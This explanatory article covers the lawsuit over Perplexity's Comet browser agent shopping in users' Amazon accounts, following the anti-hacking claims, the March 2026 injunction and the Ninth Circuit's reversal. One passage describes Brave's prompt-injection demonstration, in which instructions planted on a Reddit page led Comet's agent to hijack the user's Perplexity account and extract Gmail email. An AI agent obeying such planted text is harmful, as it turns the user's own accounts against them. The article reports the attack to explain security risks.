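# Amazon v. Perplexity: the lawsuit over an AI browser agent that shops as its user

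## How Comet shops on Amazon, and how the dispute reached court

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is a lawsuit over an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks on a person's instruction. Perplexity, a San Francisco startup best known for its AI search engine, makes a web browser named Comet. Comet includes the Assistant, an agent that can search Amazon's store, pick a product and buy it through the customer's account. Amazon sued in November 2025 to make Perplexity stop, arguing that the Assistant enters Amazon's computers without permission and in disguise. Perplexity argues that it is the customer who enters, using a tool the customer chose.

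In March 2026 a district judge barred the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts while the case ran. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out that order in August. It left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). As of December 2026, the district court has not yet decided the suit.

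### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a Comet user who has already logged in to Amazon types a request to find a well-reviewed kettle under $40 and order it. Three pieces of software on two sets of computers handle the request, and much of the legal argument depends on which piece does what. The fullest public description is in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), written for the appeals court by lawyers at the digital rights group. Although the brief supports Perplexity, the judges found its technical account consistent with what both companies had said about the system, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

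1. The browser asks Amazon's server for a page and displays it. This part of Comet runs on the user's own machine, just as Chrome or Firefox would. With the request it sends a cookie, a string of characters that Amazon issued at login and by which Amazon recognizes the account.
2. The Assistant, which runs inside the browser, takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, together with the user's instruction and, where it may help, some browsing history.
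3. Perplexity's AI systems work out the next move and send it back: open the third result, say.
4. The Assistant makes that move in the browser by clicking a link or filling in a field.
5. The browser asks Amazon for whatever page the click leads to, and the cycle starts again, until the order goes through.

Only the browser communicates directly with Amazon's servers, but Perplexity's servers decide where the Assistant clicks. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the Ninth Circuit judges as saying that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it needs both the user's direction and the servers' instructions.

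According to McSherry and colleagues, Perplexity doesn't see the user's password, because the browser alone handles it and stores it only on the user's device. Amazon alleges that the parts of Comet on the user's machine collect information from its store and pass at least some of it to Perplexity, and the screenshots in step 2 do that. If a task takes the Assistant to the customer's order history, a screenshot of that history can go to Perplexity's servers. The lawyers respond that most Amazon pages are public and that anyone can read them without an account. This is true of search results and product pages, but the last steps of a purchase require the user to be logged in.

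### The Chrome string

Every time a browser requests a page, it sends a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser to the website. Sites use the string to choose a layout, count visitors and filter out bots. Nobody checks the string, so a browser's maker can put in whatever it likes. Chrome's string still contains the names of two rival products, Mozilla and Safari, for compatibility reasons that go back decades.

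According to Amazon's complaint, which PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* quotes at length, Comet sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome even when the Assistant was controlling the browser, so Amazon's servers couldn't distinguish the visit from a person shopping in Chrome. Amazon added that other browsers with built-in agents send a distinct string when the agent acts, which lets a site tell the agent's clicks from the customer's. Amazon therefore objects to the agent's failure to identify itself more than to Comet presenting itself as Chrome.

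That distinction matters because Comet is based on Chromium, according to *Amazon Is Using a Hacking Law to Kill AI Shopping Agents* (Ho, 2026). Chromium is the open-source code that Google uses to build Chrome, and a browser built on it sends a Chrome-style user-agent string unless its maker changes the setting. Among other Chromium browsers, Opera and Microsoft Edge add their own names to the string, while Brave sends Chrome's unchanged. A Chrome string from a Chromium browser is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that anyone meant to deceive Amazon.

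Perplexity's response to Amazon's objection is better evidence. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the appeal by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Whatever the origin of its existing string, Perplexity was from then on choosing to keep it, probably to avoid being blocked.

Because the Assistant's visits carried no label, Amazon needed another way to detect them. It says that numerous engineers spent significant time analyzing network traffic and browser data to isolate Comet's "browser fingerprint", the combination of small technical traits that distinguishes one program's visits from another's. Amazon later counted this work among its losses.

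### From "Buy with Pro" to the complaint

Most of what the public knows about the year before the suit comes from Amazon's allegations in its complaint and in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter from its outside lawyer (Kaba, 2025).

The dispute began before Comet existed. In November 2024, Perplexity introduced "Buy with Pro" for its paying subscribers. A subscriber chose a product, and Perplexity ordered it through one of a small number of Amazon accounts it managed, some of which belonged to Prime, Amazon's paid membership program. Amazon objected that this broke the Prime terms and would make returns difficult, because the buyer of record was not the person who had the product. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had settled on terms.

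Comet came out on 9 July 2025, at first only for subscribers to a $200-a-month plan. Unlike "Buy with Pro", which used Perplexity's own accounts, Comet's Assistant worked in the customer's account, a difference that became important in court. Amazon says it detected the agent shortly before 4 August, when it told Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, that agents must operate openly in its store and that Comet's was not allowed there. According to the complaint, Shevelenko replied that Comet was not "agentic", which is hard to reconcile with how Perplexity was advertising it.

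On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep the agent out of customer accounts. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past it. This is probably the most damaging allegation in Amazon's account, because it suggests that Perplexity knew it was unwelcome and carried on. Proof also matters most here, since Amazon could see that the agent was back, but not whether Perplexity had written the update to get past the barrier.

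In September Amazon twice raised the matter with Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive. Amazon says he did not deny that the agent was shopping without identifying itself. On 2 October Perplexity made Comet free for everyone. In Kaba's letter of 31 October, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Chrome, identify the agent whenever it was in the store, and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do there. The letter also relied on the Conditions of Use, Amazon's contract with its customers, which includes terms for AI agents. Perplexity had until 5 p.m. on Monday 3 November to agree.

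Amazon sued the next day, Tuesday 4 November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). The injunction followed on 9 March 2026, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Some press reports mistakenly date the suit to that month.

For all the letter's talk of the Conditions of Use, Amazon built the original complaint on two anti-hacking laws, and contract law came to the fore only with the amended version. The first of the two is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, or CFAA. Congress wrote it, and a forerunner of 1984, with break-ins in mind. McSherry and colleagues recall that lawmakers had been alarmed by *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager gets into a military supercomputer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and that a House committee compared the offense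 to breaking and entering. The CFAA is a criminal statute, but it also lets the victim of an intrusion sue. To win, as Rijo sets out the test, Amazon must show that Perplexity

- intentionally accessed a computer,
- did so without authorization, or went beyond the authorization it had,
- thereby obtained information from a "protected computer", which in practice covers nearly anything connected to the internet, and
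- caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

The second law is California's counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), which forbids unauthorized access to computers, networks and data. The loss requirement was easy to meet, since Amazon put its damage at well over $260,000. The terms "access" and "authorization" were harder to apply, and neither statute was written with AI agents in mind.

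Amazon's complaint likened Perplexity to any other intruder, one whose "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Amazon asked for damages, the destruction of any data Perplexity had unlawfully obtained, and a list of every Amazon account the agent had entered through Comet. It also asked for a broad order that would stop Perplexity from accessing Amazon's protected systems with AI agents and from "providing a means for others to access" them that way. The second restriction would apply to Perplexity even if the customer is the one who accesses the systems.

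### Perplexity's reply, and what each company stands to gain

Perplexity responded publicly on 4 November with a blog post titled "Bullying is Not Innovation". The post reads more like a response to the letter than to the lawsuit, though PPC Land presents it as a response to the lawsuit. The passage in TipRanks' *Perplexity says will not be intimidated by Amazon* concerns a "legal threat" that had arrived that week, and Insurance Journal also places Perplexity's complaint about the threat before the filing.

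Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying, saying that a large corporation was using legal intimidation to block a product that makes people's lives easier. It argued that software used to be a tool, like a wrench, but that with AI agents it is also becoming labor, and that Amazon was denying people the right to hire it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site* quotes the central claim, that a "user agent" has "exactly the same permissions you have" and acts only for you. Perplexity meant its AI assistant, but in web jargon a user agent is any program that fetches pages for a person, normally the browser, which is why the user-agent string has that name. The comparison to an employee was an odd choice for Perplexity, because an employee sent into a shop has still entered it himself, and the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity in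 August 2026 on the ground that the Assistant is a tool.

Perplexity also wrote that Comet keeps login details on the user's device and never on Perplexity's servers. That claim matches the technical account given to the appeals court but doesn't cover the question about screenshots.

Perplexity also accused Amazon of acting to protect its advertising business. Amazon took in $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, 22 percent more than a year earlier, and PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* puts the yearly figure at $56 billion. Much of that money comes from sellers who pay to have their products seen by people browsing the store. When the Assistant shops, the browser still loads the page, including sponsored listings, but a model views it instead of a person. Amazon's complaint lists this as an expense, because advertisers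 pay only for ads shown to humans and Amazon must detect the agent's visits and exclude them before billing. Perplexity's accusation therefore has some support in Amazon's own filing, but that doesn't show that Amazon's other reasons are a pretext. Amazon also complained that the agent may miss the best price or delivery option, doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way, and puts customers' data at risk.

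In its public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which operate openly and accept that a restaurant or an airline may decline to take part. Ground News' *Perplexity Receives Legal Threat From Amazon over Agentic AI Shopping Tool* names two of Amazon's own agents: Rufus, a shopping assistant inside Amazon's store, and Buy For Me, which buys products from other companies' websites for customers. A customer who lets Comet choose products has less use for Rufus. Still, Amazon said it was open to partnering with outside agent developers, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Demands Perplexity Stop AI Tool's Purchasing Ability*.

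People have much less reason to switch to Perplexity's Comet browser if its assistant can't shop on Amazon, the world's largest online marketplace. But the terms of access may matter to Perplexity as much as access itself. It needs no deal with Amazon if the customer's permission is enough, but if the law requires Amazon's permission, Perplexity has to negotiate for it, and Amazon can ask it to pay a fee or label its agent, or can refuse.

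Other retailers seem less worried. Chris Jones of the consultancy PSE Consulting, quoted in PPC Land, found that almost all the merchants he spoke to were keen on AI agents as a way to reach new customers. Eric Seufert, an advertising analyst quoted in the same article, thinks agents conflict with what retailers want, which is to control the customer relationship and use what they know about customers to sell advertising. Both could be right, since retailers that sell little advertising lose little when an agent does the browsing.

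## Whether the customer's permission is enough

Amazon sued under section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA, and Perplexity disputes every element of the claim: intentional access, lack of authorization, information obtained and the $5,000 loss. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the parties in most CFAA cases dispute whether whoever accessed the computer had permission, not who accessed it. Amazon won its injunction on the issue of permission.

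Comet's users want the Assistant in their Amazon accounts, but Amazon doesn't. The CFAA doesn't define "authorization", so courts have had to work out whose permission counts.

### Amazon's argument

Amazon's case on authorization has three premises:

1. The store runs on Amazon's computers, so Amazon may decide who enters the parts that aren't open to everyone.
2. Amazon withdrew any permission Perplexity might have had, by telling it to keep the Assistant out and then blocking it.
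3. A customer can't restore permission that the owner of the computers has withdrawn.

If all three hold, the Assistant's later visits to customer accounts were unauthorized, even though each customer had asked for them.

Hardly anyone disputes that Amazon owns the computers, and its withdrawal of permission is well documented. Amazon says it asked Perplexity five times to stop, according to CyberScoop's *Federal judge blocks Perplexity’s AI browser from making Amazon purchases* (2026), and its letter of 31 October cited both anti-hacking laws. Amazon has acknowledged that Perplexity isn't a party to its Conditions of Use, but an owner doesn't need a contract with someone to tell them to stay out.

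The main disagreement is over whether the customer's permission is enough. Amazon relies on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that brought together a person's accounts on several social networks. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and it used that access to send their friends invitations promoting its own service. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

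The judges thought the users' consent was arguably enough at first. They held that after the letter Power "needed authorization both from individual Facebook users" and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. They compared Power to a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe deposit box, and who then brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can throw him out and ban him, and the friend's key doesn't entitle him to return.

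Comet's case closely resembles Power's. In both, users gave consent, the platform sent a letter and put up a technical block, and, if Amazon's allegation is right, Comet got around the block as Power had. But Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service*, a critical commentary on the case, notes that Power built a competing service, copied Facebook users' information into it and used their networks to market itself. A Comet user is still shopping at Amazon and has only handed over some of the work.

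That makes Perplexity a more sympathetic defendant, but it may not change the result. The judges in *Power Ventures* based their decision on the fact that Facebook owned the servers and had refused access. Amazon also owns its servers and has refused access. The bank in the judges' analogy had an excellent reason to exclude the man with the shotgun, but their rule doesn't require the owner to have a reason.

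### Two later rulings that narrowed the law

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, did not violate the CFAA when he looked up a license plate in a police database in exchange for money. His department's policy forbade using the database this way, but his login was valid and he was entitled to look up license plates. The Court treated authorization as a gate that is either up or down. If a person is allowed into a given part of a computer system, entering it for a bad purpose doesn't break the law. The majority warned that a broader reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

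Wu argues that this ruling protects the Assistant because the customer is allowed access and Amazon objects only to the tool the customer uses, much as the department objected only to the sergeant's purpose. But Van Buren had permission of his own, and Perplexity has none from Amazon. The ruling therefore helps Perplexity only if the company may stand in the customer's place, which is the point in dispute.

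The Court also left open whether a gate has to be technical or can be a contract or policy. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, which seems to help it under either reading. Wu replies that the barrier was a term of service written in code, because it reacted to the customer's software and left the customer's credentials valid.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ collected LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in, and sold employers analyses of their workforces, such as which employees were likely to leave. LinkedIn told it to stop and invoked the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit let hiQ continue while the case ran, reasoning that the CFAA distinguishes between computers open to the public, which anyone may access, and computers that require permission. The court found only that hiQ had raised "a serious question" on this point and did not make a final ruling.

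Under *hiQ*, Amazon's claim over search results and product pages would be weak, no matter how many cease-and-desist letters it sent. Its claim has to rest on the parts of the site that require a login, such as order histories, addresses and the checkout.

Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the *hiQ* judges quoted, doubts in Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA* that every shop login is a gate in the sense the courts had in mind. The password in *Power Ventures* guarded private messages and the database in *Van Buren* was sensitive, but many shops use accounts mainly to keep track of customers. Whether Amazon's login counts as a gate probably depends on the page. A customer's past orders are private, while a product page looks much the same whether or not the visitor has logged in.

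### The order of 9 March 2026

A preliminary injunction restrains one side before the case is decided. The judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money can't repair without the injunction, which side would suffer more from the decision, and whether an injunction is in the public interest.

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco held a hearing on Friday 6 March and ruled the following Monday. Her central finding, quoted in Courthouse News' *Amazon wins block against AI-powered shopping assistant*, was that Amazon had "strong evidence" that Perplexity, through Comet, entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", obtained private account information and sent it to its own servers to carry out the user's tasks. She relied on *Power Ventures*, which no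 court had applied to AI agents before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

The judge wasn't comfortable with the result. She called it "a close question", according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). At the hearing she said that customers should be free to use shopping assistants like Perplexity's, but that she was "kind of stuck" with a statute broad enough to cover people doing something beneficial. These remarks come from PPC Land's (2026) summary of Perplexity's appeal brief, and Perplexity naturally picked the ones that helped it. Still, they suggest that she felt bound by a precedent she might not have chosen.

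Chesney found the other conditions met as well. Perplexity had made clear that it would continue unless a court stopped it, and she treated this as irreparable harm. Perplexity feared losing its head start in AI shopping, but she answered that Comet could still use the rest of the web. On the public interest, she gave more weight to protecting computers from unauthorized access than to consumer choice and innovation.

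The order itself was broad. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) gives the fullest account of its terms:

- Perplexity could not use AI agents to access Amazon's protected computer systems, or help others to do so. "AI agents" meant any software deployed through Comet that could act on other companies' websites for a user, even semi-autonomously.
- It could not use, create or take over Amazon accounts for that purpose.
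- It had to destroy every copy of the Amazon customer data it had obtained this way, including copies that its web hosts and other suppliers held.
- It had to tell its staff about the order and certify to the court that it had complied.

Perplexity asked Chesney to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, which would compensate Perplexity if the injunction later proved wrongful. It based the figure on its market valuation, which Courthouse News puts at $21 billion. Chesney required no bond. She reasoned that the order didn't threaten the whole company or even all of Comet, and that she had too little information to estimate what losing Amazon accounts alone would cost Perplexity. That was a fair objection to the $1 billion figure, but less obviously a reason to require no bond.

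The judge refused to suspend the injunction during an appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit to do so. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect and kept it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

McCarthy called the order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. He criticized Chesney for not asking whether an agent is more like a browser or like a human assistant with borrowed credentials, whether the law of agency matters, or whether acting for a user differs from collecting data. He also found her public-interest reasoning circular: Amazon forbids the access, so the access is unauthorized, so the public has an interest in stopping it.

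The circularity charge seems right. The rest of McCarthy's criticism is too hard on Chesney, because a district judge can't overrule the Ninth Circuit, and McCarthy acknowledges that a login plus a cease-and-desist letter has almost always amounted to a violation. He mainly disagrees with *Power Ventures*. He grants that sites have real interests in securing accounts, preventing fraud and knowing when software is operating in their customers' accounts.

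### Perplexity's replies

In its appeal brief of 1 April, Perplexity argued that the account holder's permission is enough because the Assistant handles only that person's information. According to PPC Land, Perplexity likened what the Assistant sees to what a person would see "looking over the user's shoulder". The user must switch the Assistant on, log in to Amazon personally and separately approve purchases. Power Ventures, by contrast, had reached the private information of people who never agreed to it. The ACLU made a similar argument in its *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), adding that journalists and researchers depend on tools that work the same way.

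Another Ninth Circuit case supports Perplexity, at least under California's law. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), as Wu recounts it, a support company downloaded Oracle's materials for customers who had licensed them, using automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. The judges held that this didn't violate the CDAFA, because the customers were entitled to the materials and the company was collecting them on their behalf. Comet retrieving a shopper's order history for the shopper would closely resemble this.

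Amazon filed its answer three weeks later. It called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law, according to Konnath's *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (2026).

Perplexity also denied obtaining information from Amazon's computers, arguing that the data reaches it only through the user's browser. Amazon's own expert agreed that there are "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com". Perplexity added in its brief that it deletes the screenshots within 30 days. This isn't persuasive, because a screenshot of someone's order history contains information from Amazon's computers even if it reaches Perplexity through the user's browser. The expert's concession helps Perplexity much more on the question of who accessed those computers.

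The dispute over loss is closer than Amazon's spending alone would suggest. Chesney found that Amazon had spent "significantly more than $5,000", mostly on employees' time building tools to block Comet and detect its return. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* quotes her as calling the evidence "essentially undisputed". Perplexity disputes whether such spending counts as loss. Amazon showed no corrupted files, and the Supreme Court said in *Van Buren* that the CFAA's definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms" such as corrupted files. The *hiQ* judges repeated the point.

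The text of the statute favors Amazon, because it lists the cost of responding to an offense as a kind of loss, and in *Power Ventures* the court counted the hours Facebook's employees spent dealing with Power. The Supreme Court's remark was also an aside, in a criminal case that didn't depend on the amount of any loss. But Perplexity has a good practical argument that the $5,000 threshold would screen out almost nothing if the cost of blocking a visitor counted. A site could meet it by spending that much on blocking, perhaps a week of one engineer's time at a large technology company.

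McCarthy thinks Chesney acknowledged the problem and resolved it in Amazon's favor without explaining why. He writes that a few courts have required technological harm, but many have not. He thinks requiring it would be the easiest way to separate intruders like Power from harmless tools. Perplexity's position is weaker under the CDAFA, because *Van Buren* doesn't control a California statute and California courts have long accepted the cost of investigating an intrusion as a loss.

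### A human assistant and a password manager

Kerr once set up a Gmail account for his students' assignments, gave his assistant the password and asked her to collect them. In his post for Reason, he argues that she was fully authorized because she was acting as his agent: "Legally speaking, she was me." He contrasts her with a man named Rich, who bought a password to the LendingTree website from an employee of one of its customers and used it for his own profit. Rich was in the same position as someone who had stolen the password. On this test, whether it is lawful to use a borrowed login depends on whether the borrower is acting for the account holder.

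If Google wrote to the assistant and told her to stay out of Gmail, Kerr's test would still let her collect homework as long as she did it for him. Under *Power Ventures*, she would need Google's permission too, and she could commit a federal crime by logging in again. That seems absurd, mostly because of the criminal penalty and perhaps because there is no reason for the ban. It doesn't seem absurd for a department store to turn away a personal shopper, even one sent by a good customer. The example is therefore a better argument against using an anti-hacking law for these disputes than against letting sites refuse agents.

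Wu builds Kerr's idea into a rule for AI. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has the user's authorization, unless the site showed that the provider had used the visit for its own ends. Perplexity would probably satisfy this rule, since Chesney herself found that it received the account information to do what users had asked. But its brief says it also uses screenshots to identify software errors when necessary, and a strict judge might count that as a purpose of its own. The rule's weakness is that Amazon never sees the user's instruction, so it can't easily tell whether the agent is serving the user or Perplexity. Wu answers that Amazon can examine the requests that reach its servers and get the rest through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. That may work in a lawsuit between two large companies, but it does little to help a site decide which visitors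 to let in as they arrive.

A password manager is a harder case for Amazon. It stores a customer's Amazon password and fills it in at the login page, and Amazon hasn't approved every such program. Few people would call its maker a hacker, even if Amazon had sent a letter asking it to stop. The Assistant does less than a password manager at the login page, because users have to log in themselves. But a password manager does little after login, while the Assistant reads the account's pages, sends pictures of them to Perplexity and clicks where Perplexity's servers direct it to.

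There are two ways to explain why the password manager is lawful. Either its maker relies on the customer's permission, in which case Perplexity can probably do the same, or its maker never enters Amazon's computers and so needs no permission. The Ninth Circuit applied the second explanation to the Assistant when it decided the appeal on 4 August 2026, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

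The Ninth Circuit held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Wu reports that the court found Amazon would probably fail to show access by Perplexity, so it declined in a footnote to reach "the remainder of the CFAA factors". ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) also describes the ruling as being about who accesses the site, not whether Perplexity had authorization. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the CDAFA claim failed for the same reason.

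The panel therefore left open whether a customer's permission is enough. Chesney's order is no longer in effect, but the judges didn't reject her view of authorization or overrule *Power Ventures*. In the western states, a company that itself enters a site's password-protected pages still risks liability if it continues after the site has told it to stop, even if the customer has given permission.

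## Who enters Amazon's computers when an agent acts

Three judges heard Perplexity's appeal in Seattle on 11 June 2026. One worried about "unintended consequences" if the court upheld Chesney's order, because Amazon was relying on a law much older than AI agents, according to *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026). Less than eight weeks later, the panel ruled for Perplexity in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith.

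### The court's argument

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning on the CFAA runs as follows:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. "Whoever" means a person, and a company counts as one.
2. To access a computer is to enter it, or to enter some part of it such as a folder or a database. The court took this definition from *Van Buren*.
3. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. Only the browser on the user's machine does.
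4. Perplexity receives screenshots from that machine and sends instructions to the Assistant, but neither activity by itself amounts to entering Amazon's computers.
5. The Assistant is a tool and not a person, so it can't be the one who accesses them either.
6. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

The case depends on the fourth premise, that sending instructions isn't entry. The fifth premise has drawn the most attention, but calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle whose tool it is. Amazon sued Perplexity, not the Assistant, and people often use tools to break into things. The judges asked whether Perplexity "uses a tool (the Assistant)" to get in.

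Amazon disputed that premise, arguing that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant and that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as acting autonomously, like "an efficient human shopper". Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Safari, Apple's browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that an ordinary browser passively displays pages, while the Assistant decides what to do with them. In Amazon's view, those decisions are Perplexity's because they are made on its servers.

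The court said that screenshots and instructions "by themselves" don't amount to entry. It left for another case whether Perplexity could control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity would be the one entering. It didn't explain why one sentence from the user should count for more than a long series of specific instructions from Perplexity.

The court's view is intuitive, since someone who guides a friend around a shop by phone hasn't entered the shop. But the friend can refuse, whereas the Assistant is Perplexity's own software. The lack of a direct connection to Amazon's computers also can't be enough to clear Perplexity. If a thief infects a bank customer's laptop with malware that moves money while the customer is logged in, the thief has surely accessed the bank's computers, even though the thief's server communicates only with the laptop. Comet differs from the malware because Comet's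 user asked for the purchase, and the opinion would be stronger if the judges had given that fact more weight.

### Two Facebook cases and California's law

No appeals court had decided who accesses a website when an AI agent acts, so each company argued from a case about Facebook. Amazon relied on *Power Ventures*. It said the Ninth Circuit had held Power responsible even though Power, too, had carried out a simple task at its users' direction.

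The judges replied that the earlier panel had "assumed without discussion" that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had spent most of its analysis on authorization. That is a fair reply, since a point that one court merely assumes doesn't bind the next. But the judges said the two cases differed "in several respects" and gave only this one, which concerns the opinions rather than the facts. Cooley offers a factual difference, which is that Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. That would clearly separate the cases, although the judges didn't state it.

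Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a federal district court decision from California. BrandTotal's browser extension recorded what Facebook sent to users as they browsed normally, and passed the data to BrandTotal. The court declined to treat this as a CFAA violation, because the extension collected only what Meta had already sent to the user and didn't contact Meta's servers itself. The Ninth Circuit found this comparison imperfect too, since the Assistant "appears to do more than passive data collection". But Comet, like BrandTotal's extension, works without the company's servers contacting the site's, and Ropes & Gray think this decided the appeal.

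California's CDAFA is worded more favorably for Amazon than the federal statute. It forbids causing a computer to be accessed as well as accessing one, and it defines access to include causing a computer to take input or process data. The judges accepted that this definition might be broader than the federal one, but said the question was still which person accesses the computer or causes the access. They again concluded that it was the user.

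This is the least convincing part of the opinion. When Perplexity's servers instruct the Assistant to open the third search result and the browser requests that page, Perplexity is a cause of the request in the ordinary sense of the word. The user is another, and the judges, who discuss the point only briefly, don't explain why there can be only one. California courts could also disagree, because they don't have to follow a federal court's reading of a state law.

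### Criminal liability for users

The judges also supported their narrow reading of the CFAA with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favor of the accused. The rule helps Perplexity even though nobody has charged it with a crime, because the CFAA's terms mean the same thing in a civil suit as in a prosecution. The court reasoned that even if Amazon's reading was reasonable, it was novel and far from the law's purpose of preventing hacking.

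That reading could also have made Amazon's customers criminals. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, a person who asked the Assistant to buy a kettle might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress wanted this.

There is good reason to resist Amazon's reading, but the court's alternative treats users as the ones who access the computers. In comments added to McCarthy's analysis of the ruling, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring anti-hacking claims against users. Such a claim would probably fail while a customer's account is valid, because *Van Buren* protects people who enter where they are allowed to and then break a rule. A breach of contract claim is more realistic, since customers have agreed to Amazon's Conditions of Use.

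### Harm and the public interest

The panel also disagreed with Chesney about the other conditions for an injunction. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, which would drive customers away. The judges accepted that losing customers or goodwill can be irreparable harm, but found Amazon's evidence weak. They contrasted it with a case in which US customs had detained goods that a company had already promised to new customers, which obviously damaged the company's reputation. A Comet user who gets a poor deal may well blame the Assistant, because the user chose to shop with it.

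Amazon's security evidence fared no better. Perplexity said it had fixed the problems and that Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce them. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

The general danger is real, however. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes an attack on Comet demonstrated by Brave, a rival browser maker. In the demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page where an attacker had planted instructions. The agent followed them, and the attacker took over the user's Perplexity account and extracted email from their Gmail. This technique, called prompt injection, works because AI models don't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from the text they are reading. An attacker could use it to buy things on Amazon with a customer's account. Still, Amazon needed evidence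 that this was likely to happen in its store, and it had little evidence of that.

The court mostly relied on its view of the merits to assess the balance of hardships and the public interest. It reasoned that Perplexity had spent large sums on a product that probably broke neither law, so stopping it would burden the company needlessly and limit consumer choice and the development of a new technology. McCarthy had accused Chesney of circular reasoning on the public interest, and the panel's reasoning is circular in much the same way, though it reached the opposite result. The circularity matters less here because Amazon had to satisfy every condition and had already failed the first.

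### The friend-of-court briefs

Outside groups had filed friend-of-court briefs, which let people who aren't parties to a case argue for one side. McSherry and colleagues wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organizations. They mainly argued that providing a tool for reaching a website isn't the same as accessing it, and that a developer isn't liable for where users go. The court adopted a similar argument. They added that Chesney's reading would let site owners control what software people browse with, which would deter useful tools and weaken competition. Mozilla has an interest in that point because a site that can block Comet might also block Firefox.

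The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, wrote mainly about research. People who investigate online platforms often need software to do it at a useful scale, for example to test whether housing and job sites discriminate by race or sex. MediaPost's *News Industry At Odds With Free Speech Advocates Over Amazon's Perplexity Ban* notes that such work often breaks the sites' rules. If a site's objection were enough to make using an automated tool count as hacking, a platform could threaten researchers with prosecution for work that embarrassed it. The Knight Institute's Jake Karr called the ruling "a win for user control".

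News publishers, whose reporters use some of the same tools, sided with Amazon. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group, argued that users can't "pass along" their right to enter password-protected areas to a company the site's owner has told to stay out. Digital Content Next also backed Amazon and, according to Press Gazette, objected to Perplexity exploiting protected content for profit. PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing* lists The New York Times, The Washington Post and NPR as members of the group. The Software & Information Industry Association also asked the court to uphold the injunction, according to Ground News' *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*.

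Because the News/Media Alliance's argument concerns authorization, publishers can raise it again in a case where the AI company is the one who enters.

### Four ways to build a shopping agent

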